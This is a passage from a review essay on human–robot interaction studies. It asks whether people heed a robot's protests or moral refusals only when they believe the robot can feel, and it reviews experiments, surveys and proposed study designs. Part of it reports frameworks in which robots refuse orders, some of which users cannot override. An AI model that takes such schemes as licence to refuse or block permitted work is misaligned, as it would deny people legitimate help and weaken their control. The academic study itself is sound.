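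| Percentage of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 | 64 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| They agreed with Robovie that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |

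Most of the younger children sided with Robovie on every point. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, but nearly three-quarters still agreed that Robovie had been treated unfairly. Of all the children, 98% said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and none objected to putting a broom there. When it was suggested that somebody was controlling Robovie from a computer, 81% rejected the idea.

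Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of whether a child was making a moral judgement. The child had to say that shutting Robovie away was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or Robovie's welfare. On this test, 31% of the children judged it immoral to shut Robovie away, compared with 74% who judged it immoral to shut a person away.

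The experiment had no version in which Robovie did not object, so it does not show how far the objection itself influenced the children. They might have disapproved of the interruption anyway. The comparison with the broom does not isolate the effect of the objection either, because Robovie had hugged the children as well as pleaded.

The children's judgements also had little effect on what they did at the time. At most four of the 90 spoke up while the adult put Robovie away, although more than half later said that it was wrong. The adult's authority is a likely reason, and shyness or surprise may have contributed. The children's behaviour alone would have suggested that hardly any of them took the objection seriously.

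The children's answers about fairness are a problem for the claim that people heed a robot only if they think it can feel. 88% of the children agreed with Robovie's complaint and 60% said it had feelings, so at least 28% agreed with the complaint without saying it had feelings. Among the 15-year-olds, at least 30% did. Kahn and colleagues also grouped the children by their answers to the whole interview, and found eight who strongly defended Robovie's moral standing but were doubtful about its mental life.

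A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the interviewer invited agreement by repeating Robovie's complaint and asking whether the child agreed. The complaint was also partly factual, since Robovie had lost its turn. Children know the rules of a guessing game and can see that someone has broken them without deciding whether the player who lost a turn has feelings.

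## Refusals made on moral grounds or for someone else's sake

Robots that plead not to be switched off or shut away are objecting to what will happen to them. A robot can also refuse an order because obeying would hurt someone else or would simply be wrong. These refusals are the most direct challenge to the claim that people heed a robot only if they see it as a moral patient.

In the third tower experiment, half of the participants spared a tower that another robot had built, but the robot that spoke up for the builder also sobbed. Researchers have since studied calmer robots that refuse to help people cheat, steal or bully, but they have mostly asked people what they think of the refusal instead of recording whether anyone drops the order.

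### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Timing: can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Role: does its position oblige it to do this for this person?
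5. Permissibility: would doing it break a moral or social norm?

A care-home robot could refuse to follow a resident to a bedroom because its role requires it to stay in the common room. A robot that needs another floorboard should not tear a board off the neighbour's fence, because that is not permissible.

Objections based on the first four conditions do not appeal to the robot's welfare. An objection about permissibility can, because this condition covers needless damage to the robot as well as harm to people, property and the environment. But Briggs and colleagues list the robot separately from "humans and other moral patients", and give certain animals as their example of other moral patients. They also say a robot should object to walking off a cliff partly for the sake of its teammates or owners, who may not want to lose it.

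In the tower experiments, the robot complained that it had worked hard on its tower. This complaint doesn't fit neatly into any of the five conditions. It could count as an objection about permissibility if there is a norm against destroying someone's work, but the robot did not mention one.

Briggs and colleagues also describe a demonstration in which a person tells a Nao standing on a desk to walk forward. The robot refuses because there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the order, it objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and repeats the order, and the robot walks. The person heeds the objection by addressing the robot's reason for it, but does not withdraw the order.

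### Who may overrule the robot

Slavkovik and colleagues set out which refusals a user may override, depending mainly on the reason for the refusal.

| Reason for refusing | Example | May the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A guide dog's owner would step in front of a car | Yes |
| Danger to others or the surroundings | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers | No |
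| Danger to the machine | A taxi would wreck itself by driving off the road | Only in an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | An assistant would have to send phishing emails | Yes |
| The order is inefficient | Another robot is already due to clean the floor | Only in an emergency |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that users should not override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers cannot consent to the risk. Yet they let the user override the refusal in the phishing case, where the email's victims cannot consent either. They also write that the guide dog's owner should have no choice, although their general rule lets users accept danger to themselves.

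To override a refusal about safety or efficiency, users would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability. To override one made on moral or legal grounds, they would also have to argue with the machine, which would explain the norm and the reason for it. This design would make a moral objection harder to ignore, whatever the user believed about the machine's feelings.

### A mild question or a rebuke

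A robot also has to decide how bluntly to refuse. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) applied politeness theory, which concerns people's "face", or public self-image. People want others to approve of them and their wishes (positive face), and they want to act without interference (negative face). A remark that damages either is a face threat. Refusing an order on moral grounds threatens both, because it expresses disapproval of what the person wanted and gets in their way. Jackson and colleagues predicted that people would respond best to a refusal whose face threat was in proportion to the offence.

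In one study, 58 people watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, taught two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either mildly asked whether the student should really be requesting this or gave a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

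Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and only this combination clearly made them like Pepper less. The Bayes factor for the drop in likeability was about 96, which is very strong evidence of a drop but does not measure its size. There was weak evidence that participants found the mild question not harsh enough for the request about the wallet, but it did not clearly make them like Pepper less. Jackson and colleagues therefore advised designers to choose the milder wording when unsure.

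This study measured opinions of the robot, not whether people heeded its refusal. The participants had not given Pepper an order themselves, and the videos ended without showing whether the student asked again. Likeability is also a poor measure of whether people will heed a robot. In Horstmann and colleagues' shutdown experiment, how much people liked the robot did not explain how long they hesitated to switch it off.

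The closest measure to heeding was how permissible participants thought it would be for Pepper to do as the student asked. These ratings depended only on what the student had asked for. They did not differ meaningfully between stern and mild refusals, so there was no sign that a stern refusal was more persuasive, which should have lowered them. Pepper objected in every video, however, so the study cannot show whether objecting at all changed anyone's mind.

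Jackson and colleagues assumed that robots have no face to protect, so they considered only the threat to the human's face. They did not ask whether it would be wrong to insult or overrule Pepper. Viewers could judge the robot's replies by considering the absent student's wallet and the fairness of the game.

Briggs and colleagues also report a follow-up with 118 people that varied whether the robot and the person giving the order seemed male or female. Men liked a male-seeming robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-seeming one less. Both robots gave the same reason for refusing, so people's opinion of a refusal depends partly on who refuses.

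### Playing the person who asks

In *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), participants made the improper requests themselves. Thirty-one people from a university played "Riley", who was building a circuit with a robot and an absent teammate, Sam. A laptop prompted them to ask the robot to share Sam's payment code, falsify the team's results, agree that Sam was incompetent, or help play a harmless prank on Sam.

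The robot had four replies. The blunt one called the request "absolutely wrong", and the formal one apologised and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things". The third was chummy and sarcastic, and the fourth vaguely expressed surprise. Participants rated how likely each reply was to address the request effectively, on a scale from 1 to 7. The blunt and formal replies averaged 5.3 and 5.0, and the other two 4.1 and 3.7. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, found the same pattern when 200 people watched the scenes on video.

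These ratings are predictions about whether a reply would work. In Mott and colleagues' first experiment, as in the tower task, people gave orders and a robot refused them, but the laptop determined what people asked next. They could not insist or relent, and they had nothing to gain if the robot gave in.

In the second study, the researchers also asked participants what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in a real workplace. Some asked whether it had authority over the team "like a manager or supervisor", and others whether it would report them. One wondered whether it would "switch or submit" if people pushed it. The researchers grouped the comments into three themes: the robot's technical abilities, its social setting and its power. None of the themes concerned whether the robot could be hurt. The questions about authority fit the role account.

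### Which reason people prefer

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, used videos in which someone tells a calm Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person, Gabby. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. The task would be both wrong and difficult for the robot, so it has two possible reasons to refuse.

For each of three requests, 97 people watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred.

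| Refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "I cannot do that", with no reason | 20 (7%) |
| It would be wrong | 132 (45%) |
| It would probably fail | 13 (4%) |
| It would be wrong and would probably fail | 126 (43%) |

In 258 of the 291 choices, people preferred a refusal that included the moral reason. Their preferences hardly changed with what was in the cup or how hard the task was. This fits the justification account, and unlike the tower experiments, the study included a refusal without a reason. But people can want a robot to explain its refusal without being persuaded by the explanation.

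Some comments fit the explanation that people give up when a robot seems unable to comply. One person preferred to hear both reasons because a robot that said the task was impossible "would satisfy the person and they would cease insisting".

Another participant chose the moral refusal because it showed "the most human emotion". This complicates the argument against the patiency hypothesis. A robot that shows concern for Gabby may seem more capable of feeling, and so more like a moral patient, even without mentioning itself. Moral typecasting instead predicts that a robot acting as a moral agent will seem harder to hurt. Hanson and colleagues did not measure how much feeling people saw in the robot, so their study cannot show which account is right.

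### Does it help to mention harm to the robot?

Kuzmenko and Shvai's vignette study about an overloaded crate included a refusal that mentioned harm to "me or others". They needed data on human reactions for their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which AI programs learn when to obey, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer.

Fifty-four people took part, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Each read ten scenarios in which a robot was given a risky order in places such as hospitals, laboratories and warehouses. In each scenario, the robot was randomly assigned to obey, refuse with an expression of concern, or refuse and offer a safer alternative. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

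| Response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Obeys despite the risk | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers an alternative | 6.20 |

Refusing made a difference of more than three points, but trust was almost the same for both kinds of refusal, so there is no sign that mentioning harm to the robot made people trust it more. The high empathy ratings may only reflect the robot's worry or its care for other people. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe these refusals in general as about harm to humans, and they did not test the word "me" separately. To find out whether it matters, they would need to compare "it could harm me" with "it could harm someone nearby" in otherwise identical sentences.

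The study also did not include a plain refusal, so it cannot show how much either the concern or the alternative added. The simulation does include plain refusals, but its simulated users gain or lose trust by rules the researchers fitted to the vignette ratings, so its results are not further evidence about people. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that trust, empathy and blame are only proxies for whether people would accept a refusal or cooperate.

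### Approval without a test of behaviour

Approval in these studies is so widespread that it probably does not depend on seeing the robot as able to suffer. Ladak and colleagues' respondents credited AI systems with very little feeling, yet people wanted a moral reason in 89% of the choices that Hanson and colleagues recorded. Most people evidently think a robot can have a good reason to refuse, even though they do not think it has much of an inner life. If they would also act on that reason, they do not need to see a robot as a moral patient to heed its objection.

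It is unclear whether people who agree with a robot's moral objection would act on it. Agreeing that a robot should not look in a wallet is easier for someone watching a video than for the person who wants the money, who has something to lose. No known experiment from 2024 to 2026 measured how many people drop an order after a robot refuses it on moral grounds; the studies recorded trust, preferences and predictions of effectiveness.

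Researchers could fairly easily turn Mott and colleagues' scenario into such an experiment. Participants could earn a real bonus if the robot falsified their results at a teammate's expense. They could repeat the request as often as they liked, and the robot would calmly object that this was unfair to the teammate. The researchers would measure whether participants thought the robot could be harmed before it objected. If those who thought it could not be harmed still withdrew the request because of the teammate, the "only if" version of the patiency hypothesis would be false.

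### Moral advice and real cheating

Studies of robots as moral advisers have measured how people act when tempted. In *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) gave people a chance to cheat for a bonus in a dice game. Participants first watched a clip in which a human or a Nao robot gave them moral advice or none. The advice was that cheating is morally wrong, that it would make them a cheater, or that a good member of their online community of paid workers would not do it.

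The appeal to the community reduced cheating when a human made it, but no advice from the robot did. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested robot advice again in three studies with 1,693 people, reported in *Can robot advisers encourage honesty?*, and still did not find that it deterred cheating.

These results are a reason not to treat approval as influence. They also fit poorly with the justification account, since the same reason had a clear effect only when a human gave it. People may need to see the speaker as a fellow moral being before they listen to its moral views. But the appeal to the community may also have been unconvincing from a robot, which was not one of the workers. Finding an effect for the human but not for the robot also does not by itself prove that the two effects differed.

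Advice is also easier to ignore than a refusal. The participants could disregard the Nao and cheat without its help, but someone whose robot refuses an order has to decide whether to persuade it, override it or do the job themselves.

In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) had 555 people read about a repairman who could divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. A human or robot assistant advised him to divert it or to leave it alone. Participants trusted advisers who recommended diverting the train (4.7 out of 7) more than those who recommended leaving it alone (3.9). The difference between human and robot advisers was smaller (4.5 compared with 4.1), so trust depended more on the recommendation than on whether a human or a robot gave it.

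Human advisers scored higher than robots on moral trust, which covers whether an adviser is ethical and sincere (4.5 versus 3.7). Trust in the adviser's reliability and ability did not differ overall. People may therefore be more willing to accept a robot's warnings than its moral judgements.

The gap in moral trust could be even wider than measured, because Starr and colleagues excluded the 39% of participants in the robot group who rejected the idea of blaming a robot at all. Those people apparently did not see the robot as a moral agent, and they may be the least likely to accept its moral objections. When a robot refuses on principle, seeing it as a moral agent could therefore matter more than seeing it as something that can be harmed.

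## Experiments that change how much mind people see in a robot

In most of the experiments with protesting robots, participants rated the robot only after deciding whether to insist. Other researchers first tell people that a robot can or cannot feel, or show someone hurting or helping it, and then measure how much mind people see in the robot and how much they care about its treatment.

The patiency hypothesis is that people care more about what happens to a robot if they see it as able to feel, and that people who care take its objection seriously. These experiments test the first part. They also show the reverse effect, that hurting or helping a robot can change how much mind people see in it.

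### The harm-made mind

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, had participants read about George, a complex social robot. Participants attributed more mind to George when they read that a scientist had stabbed the robot with a scalpel than when they read a version without the stabbing. The same happened with a corpse, and with a patient in a vegetative state whose nurse had deliberately unplugged the food supply. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* reports that people credited the victims with more capacity for emotion, hunger, self-control and planning, although being stabbed is not evidence of any of these capacities.

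Ward explains the effect as dyadic completion, in which people who see a wrong infer that it has a victim. The effect reversed when the victim clearly already had a mind. People who read that a boss had physically abused an employee thought she was less able to feel pain than did people who read about the same boss behaving normally.

The original story encouraged readers to see a mind in the robot, George, by crediting him with "surprising emotional capabilities". Wieringa and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with 429 and then 677 people, and added a version in which George had no emotional abilities. George's caretaker, Dr. Richardson, either oiled the robot's circuits or stabbed its sensors, out of envy in the first experiment and boredom in the second. Participants then rated how much they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

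| George's abilities | First experiment: stabbed | First experiment: oiled | Second experiment: stabbed | Second experiment: oiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| No emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing raised the ratings slightly in both experiments. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in the first and 2% in the second, compared with 8% and 14% for the description of George's emotional abilities. Every average was well below the midpoint of 4, so the stabbing mostly moved people from strong disagreement to milder disagreement.

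Wieringa and colleagues found no overall difference between the stabbed robot and the oiled one in how much general mind people saw, including abilities such as planning and feeling fear. Their analysis found two opposing effects behind this result. In the second experiment, the stabbing raised perceived pain, and people who saw more pain also saw more mind, which added 0.20 points to the mind rating. But among people who gave the robot the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing rated its mind 0.21 points lower. The researchers concluded that people both humanise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it. They suggested that people might deny the robot a mind to justify the harm, or might correct an automatic reaction on reflection.

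The negative effect could arise without any dehumanisation, because it comes from comparing people who gave the robot the same pain rating. Someone who gives an oiled robot a 3 for pain is probably quick to see minds in machines generally, while someone who gives a stabbed robot a 3 may have done so only because of the stabbing, and would be expected to see less mind in it overall. The small rise in perceived pain does not have this weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned people to read about the stabbing or the oiling.

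Visible damage may lead people to see more mind in a robot whether or not they see an attacker. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people a picture of a human or robotic face, with or without a burn. In front of the face, a hand held out either a taser or a flower. People attributed somewhat more mind to a burned face than to an unburned one, but the taser and the flower made no significant difference. For the robot, the burn added only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If visible damage is enough, people might also see slightly more mind in a robot that shows distress, even before they decide whether it is being wronged.

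### Helping a robot

Helping a robot can also lead people to see more mind in it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. Depending on the version of the story, either the participant or the relative then repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room. When the relative acted, the participant looked on.

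People who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated it as more capable of feeling pleasure than did people who imagined moving it. The difference explained about 14% of the variation in ratings, a large effect by the usual standards. There was no effect when the relative did the repairing.

Those who imagined making the repair also granted the robot more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, but they were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Perceived pleasure statistically accounted for the differences in moral rights and in reluctance to throw the robot away. The small sample consisted of acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants. The difference between acting and watching was only marginally significant for moral rights (p = .071).

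People who spare a robot's tower also act themselves instead of watching, so the same effect could raise their ratings of its mind.

### What this means for a protest

When a robot kneels and sobs, the person giving the order looks like someone about to do harm. If a story about a stabbing can make people think a robot is slightly more capable of pain, a protest might too. People who relent could then truthfully report that the robot seemed to have feelings. A researcher could conclude that the protest worked because they already believed this, when the protest may have created the belief.

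This does not refute the patiency hypothesis. The robot's protest may lead people to see it as something that can be harmed, which may then lead them to relent. But they may instead relent because the order seems wrong, and see the robot as a victim only as a by-product of that judgment.

To find out whether perceived patiency (seeing a robot as something that can be harmed) changes behaviour, researchers have to change it by some means other than the robot's protest. If they only ask people about the robot before it objects, they miss any perceived patiency that the protest creates. If they ask between the protest and the decision, they can measure it but cannot tell whether it came before or after people judged the order to be wrong.

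### An assistant that enjoys a cool breeze

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports the largest experiments of this kind. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four with 2,702 people in the United States, using a fictional AI assistant called Corion that does calculations and searches for information. They varied whether Corion was sentient (able to sense and feel) and whether it was autonomous (able to govern itself).

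The sentient Corion had moods and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze blew through the room, while the non-sentient version felt nothing. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone switched it on. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the third and fourth used all four combinations of the two.

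Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. The researchers measured moral treatment by asking how much people agreed with statements, for example that it is wrong to physically damage robots and AIs without their consent. They also measured "perceived harm", meaning the harm AI might do to *people*, including future generations.

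The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations. The figures for the third and fourth experiments were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: moral treatment | Sentience: moral treatment | Autonomy: perceived harm from AI | Sentience: perceived harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | Not varied | 0.28 | Not varied |
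| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.24 (p = .054) | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | No significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 | No significant effect |

Telling people that an AI can feel makes them somewhat more concerned about how people treat AI. This is good evidence for the first half of the patiency hypothesis, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random and the effect appeared clearly in both of the larger experiments.

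Pauketat and colleagues concluded that sentience mattered more than autonomy, with an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. But those averages cover seven outcomes, including ratings of Corion's mind, where sentience had a much larger effect. On moral treatment alone, the averages weighted by sample size are about 0.32 for sentience and 0.25 for autonomy, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

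In the fourth experiment, people seem to have cared about Corion's autonomy partly for its own sake, which counts against the view that moral concern depends on perceived feeling. They expressed the least concern when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, but not significantly more when it had both abilities than when it had one. People may have taken autonomy as a sign of feeling, and the researchers report that perceived sentience helped explain the moral ratings. But the autonomy description raised perceived sentience only about a tenth as much as the sentience description did, while raising moral treatment almost as much. People may have thought it wrong to override an AI that has goals, as some participants in the tower experiments may have thought it wrong to override a reluctant robot.

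Autonomy also made AI seem more dangerous in all three experiments that varied it. Refusing an order shows autonomy, so a robot that refuses might get more consideration but also make people more suspicious. Some people might insist that it obey to assert their authority over it.

### A large change in belief and a small change in concern

In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 6 to 69 out of 100, a difference of 2.9 standard deviations. Moral treatment rose by only about a tenth as much. One reason is that the questions about mind were about Corion, while the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A person could think it cruel to make Corion work overtime without changing their mind about chatbots. The description may therefore have raised concern for Corion itself by more.

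The rating of 69 may also overstate what people believed. Participants had just read that Corion felt pleasure and had moods, so a high rating could mean only that they had understood the story, not that they believed a robot could have feelings.

Wieringa and colleagues found a similar gap between what people believed about one particular robot, George, and how they judged harm to it. Describing George as emotional clearly increased how much pain people thought it could feel, but had little effect on how wrong they thought the stabbing was. People tended to judge the stabbing as worse when George could show emotions, but the difference narrowly missed significance in both experiments (p of about .08 in each).

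People condemned the stabbing even though they mostly disagreed that George could feel pain. They rated it 2.3 on average in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). They may have been condemning Dr. Richardson's spite or the damage to an expensive machine. Either way, people can think that someone is mistreating a robot without believing that the robot suffers, and they might then also agree with the robot when it objects.

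### Sacrificing a robot to save people

LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes a 2019 study in which Nijssen, Paulus and colleagues asked people a harder question than whether robots deserve respect. Participants imagined that they could save a group of injured people by putting one individual at risk. That individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that looked like a machine. Some participants first read a story portraying the robot as compassionate, or as having its own perceptions, experiences and thoughts.

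The more human the robot seemed, the less willing people were to sacrifice it, and Paulus reported that attributing feelings to it made a particular difference. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) likewise reports that people were less likely to sacrifice a robot with thoughts, pain and emotions for the sake of anonymous humans. LMU says "many" people would let the injured humans suffer to spare the robot, but neither account gives percentages, so the size of that group is unclear.

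This is stronger evidence of moral concern than a rating of whether robots deserve respect, because sparing the robot in the story leaves people in danger. But those people were imaginary too. Participants who declined to sacrifice the robot may have disliked intervening, though that could not explain why the description of the robot changed their answers. The stories also gave the robot a history and a kind character as well as feelings. Those details make it more interesting and likeable than an anonymous machine, and readers usually want a character they know to survive.

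### Robots that nobody can tell from humans

People are harder to persuade that a robot can feel when the only evidence is its behaviour. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, asked people about future robots that look, move and converse exactly like humans. In one experiment, some participants saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy. Others saw the same photograph but were told she was an advanced robot. Both groups rated how much she seemed to have consciousness and a soul on a scale from 0 to 10. The human averaged 8.6 and the robot 1.7, a difference of almost three standard deviations.

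De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency anti-robot speciesism and argue that people deny the robot a mind because it is not biological. "Speciesism" implies prejudice, but people may have doubted, as many philosophers do, that a machine that behaves like a person must have experiences like a person's. The result suggests that most people would not be convinced a protesting robot was distressed, even if it sobbed exactly as a person would.

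An argument seems to work better. In another experiment, 200 people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Belief that robots could eventually be conscious averaged 6.4 out of 10 in the first group and 3.0 in the second. The first group was also more comfortable with the idea of shopping in a store with a humanoid robot on the staff (5.1 compared with 3.9, or about 0.45 standard deviations).

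However, comfort is different from moral concern. In the only measure with real consequences, participants chose which of two organisations would receive a dollar on their behalf. Half of those who had watched the first video chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The choice was also a poor test of concern, because the researchers described the society as working to advance humanlike robots, not to protect them.

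The last experiment did measure moral concern. De Freitas and colleagues told 519 people about robots that are physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group learned nothing more. A second group learned that the robots die as their parts gradually wear out. A third learned that the robots work in radioactive mines, where damage kills them early.

| What people learned | Capacity to understand harm (0–100) | Moral concern (0–100) |
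|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 51 |
| The robots wear out and die | 49 | 49 |
| The robots die from work in radioactive mines | 40 | 35 |

People who read about the mines rated the robots 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations less able to understand harm than the other two groups did, and were 0.50 to 0.57 standard deviations less concerned about them. The researchers infer that people play down a robot's mind to avoid feeling bad about exploiting it. In their mediation analysis, lower ratings of this ability accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the difference in concern. Even that share is uncertain, because participants answered both sets of questions on the same page and may have lowered one rating to match the other.

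The role account could explain much of the rest. The robots in the mines had a job nobody wants a human to do, and people may think robots are meant for dangerous work.

The scalpel raised perceived pain, but the mines had the opposite effect. This is probably because readers could condemn Dr. Richardson as a villain, whereas the mines serve people in general, so readers had an interest in excusing them. Ordering a robot to do a useful job is more like sending it down a mine, so a person who gives such an order may respond to the robot's protest by seeing less mind in it.

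### Hearing about a mind and seeing a robot fall over

A description of a robot's mind may have much less effect on people once they see the robot in action. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, told 559 people either that a robot was a simple tool or that it could think and feel. Everyone then watched one of two videos of Atlas, a humanoid robot. In one, it stacked boxes successfully. In the other, a man knocked the box away from it with a hockey stick and then pushed the robot to the ground.

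People reported about 1.1 points more empathy for the robot on a five-point scale, or 0.8 standard deviations, when the man knocked it down. The description made a difference of at most 0.2 points. The researchers had excluded people who could not recall which kind of robot they had read about, so a failure to notice the description does not explain why this difference was so small.

In a second experiment with 396 people, Grundke and colleagues described the robot's mind in the video instead of in a separate text. This time a robot presented as having a mind received about 0.6 points more empathy than one presented as a tool, while harm added only about 0.3 points. Information about a robot's mind can affect empathy, but what people see may outweigh a paragraph of text.

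### Experiments with a real choice

In almost all of these studies, people read a story or watched a video and then filled in a questionnaire. George, Corion and the robots in the mines never objected to anything, and no participant had given them an order. The results show that seeing a robot as able to feel can increase moral concern for it, but not that this concern makes people heed its objection.

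Two experiments come closer. In one, described by Wieringa and colleagues, people hesitated longer before striking a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had read a story about its preferences and experiences. The story changed how people treated a real robot, but the robot did not object, and the story may have made it seem charming without making it seem able to suffer.

The other comes from Wieringa's doctoral research, which Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* summarises. Participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most had no problem shaking a silent one, but when the robot made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. Unlike participants in the tower task, these people gave up a shorter task to spare the robot. But the experiment varied the robot's distress, not what people believed about its mind, and some participants may just have wanted the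 noise to stop.

### An experiment that joins the two halves

A combined experiment would change what people believe about a robot, have the robot object to an order, and make heeding the objection burdensome. For example, participants could have a robot move a stack of heavy boxes, knowing that they would have to unpack and carry by hand anything it did not lift. The experimenters would tell everyone that a technician was going to replace the robot's arm that evening regardless, so sparing the arm would not save the robot's owner money.

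Beforehand, participants would watch one of three videos about the robot. In the first, an engineer would explain that damage causes the robot something like pain. The second would describe the robot as registering damage but feeling nothing. The third would describe it as feeling nothing but setting its own goals, because the experiments with Corion suggest that autonomy can lead people to feel moral concern for a robot even if they think it has no feelings. All three would describe the same strength, price and job. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the claim about pain was false.

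The robot would then lift the boxes without comment for some participants. For the rest, it would stop at the heaviest box and object, "That will damage my arm. Please don't make me lift it." This objection makes sense whether or not the robot has feelings. A plea about fear would contradict the video about an unfeeling robot, and people might hesitate because they were confused, as they may have been in Horstmann and colleagues' shutdown experiment. The hidden operator should not know which video a participant had watched.

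The main result would be how many people repeated the order. To see whether those people had heeded the objection, the researchers could put a gauge beside the robot to show the strain on its arm. Someone who checked the gauge and then repeated the order would have heeded the objection but overruled it.

Researchers should also vary when they ask about the robot's capacity to feel. They could randomly assign a third of the participants to answer before the objection, a third straight after it and a third only at the end, after the decision. Higher ratings in the second group than in the first would show that the objection itself had raised perceived patiency. A further difference in the third group would suggest that people had adjusted their view of the robot to fit what they had done or how it had responded.

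Such an experiment would need many more people than the tower experiments had. The video about pain might change behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations, about as much as Corion's sentience changed moral treatment. If roughly 42% of people relent on average, as in the tower experiments, then about 48% would relent for a robot that feels pain and 36% for one that feels nothing. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 260 people in each of those two groups. The groups whose robot did not object could be smaller, since almost nobody spares such a robot.

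If the video about pain made more people relent when the robot objected, but made little difference when it stayed silent, then seeing the robot as a moral patient would have made its objection more effective. The third video would show whether believing that the robot is autonomous has the same effect. The "only if" version of the hypothesis could be tested separately on people who watched the second video but still rated the robot as unable to feel or be wronged. If some of them checked the gauge because of what the robot said, they would have heeded a robot they did not see as a moral patient.

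## What people say about harming robots: surveys and interviews

If people heed a robot's objection only when they see the robot as a moral patient, then the number who see it that way must be at least as large as the number who heed it. In the tower experiments, 42% of people spared the tower when the robot was due to protest. This is only a rough guide to how many heeded the robot, because people can comply for other reasons, or heed the objection and still not comply. Still, if hardly anyone thinks a robot can be harmed, the "only if" version of the patiency hypothesis is hard to defend.

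### How many people think a machine can feel

About 17% of Americans think that some existing AI is sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The share was almost the same in 2021, at 18%, although far more people now use AI. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which 20% thought that some existing AI could have positive and negative experiences, but only 10% thought ChatGPT could.

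In May 2024, for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues instead asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for probabilities. They defined "subjective experience" as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median estimate of the chance that an AI already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority gave much larger figures. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may be more sceptical if the definition stresses pleasure and pain.

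They also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they granted it any moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. This counts against the idea that people spared the tower because they saw a small chance that the robot minded, since most people set a much higher threshold when a survey asks them to name one.

These figures seem to count against the strong hypothesis, since 17% is less than half of 42%, but they concern AI in general. A person who doubts that any AI is sentient may still see distress in a robot that is sobbing in front of them. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) combined six studies in which 967 people watched or interacted with Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. About half said yes when asked whether Ray had "a mind".

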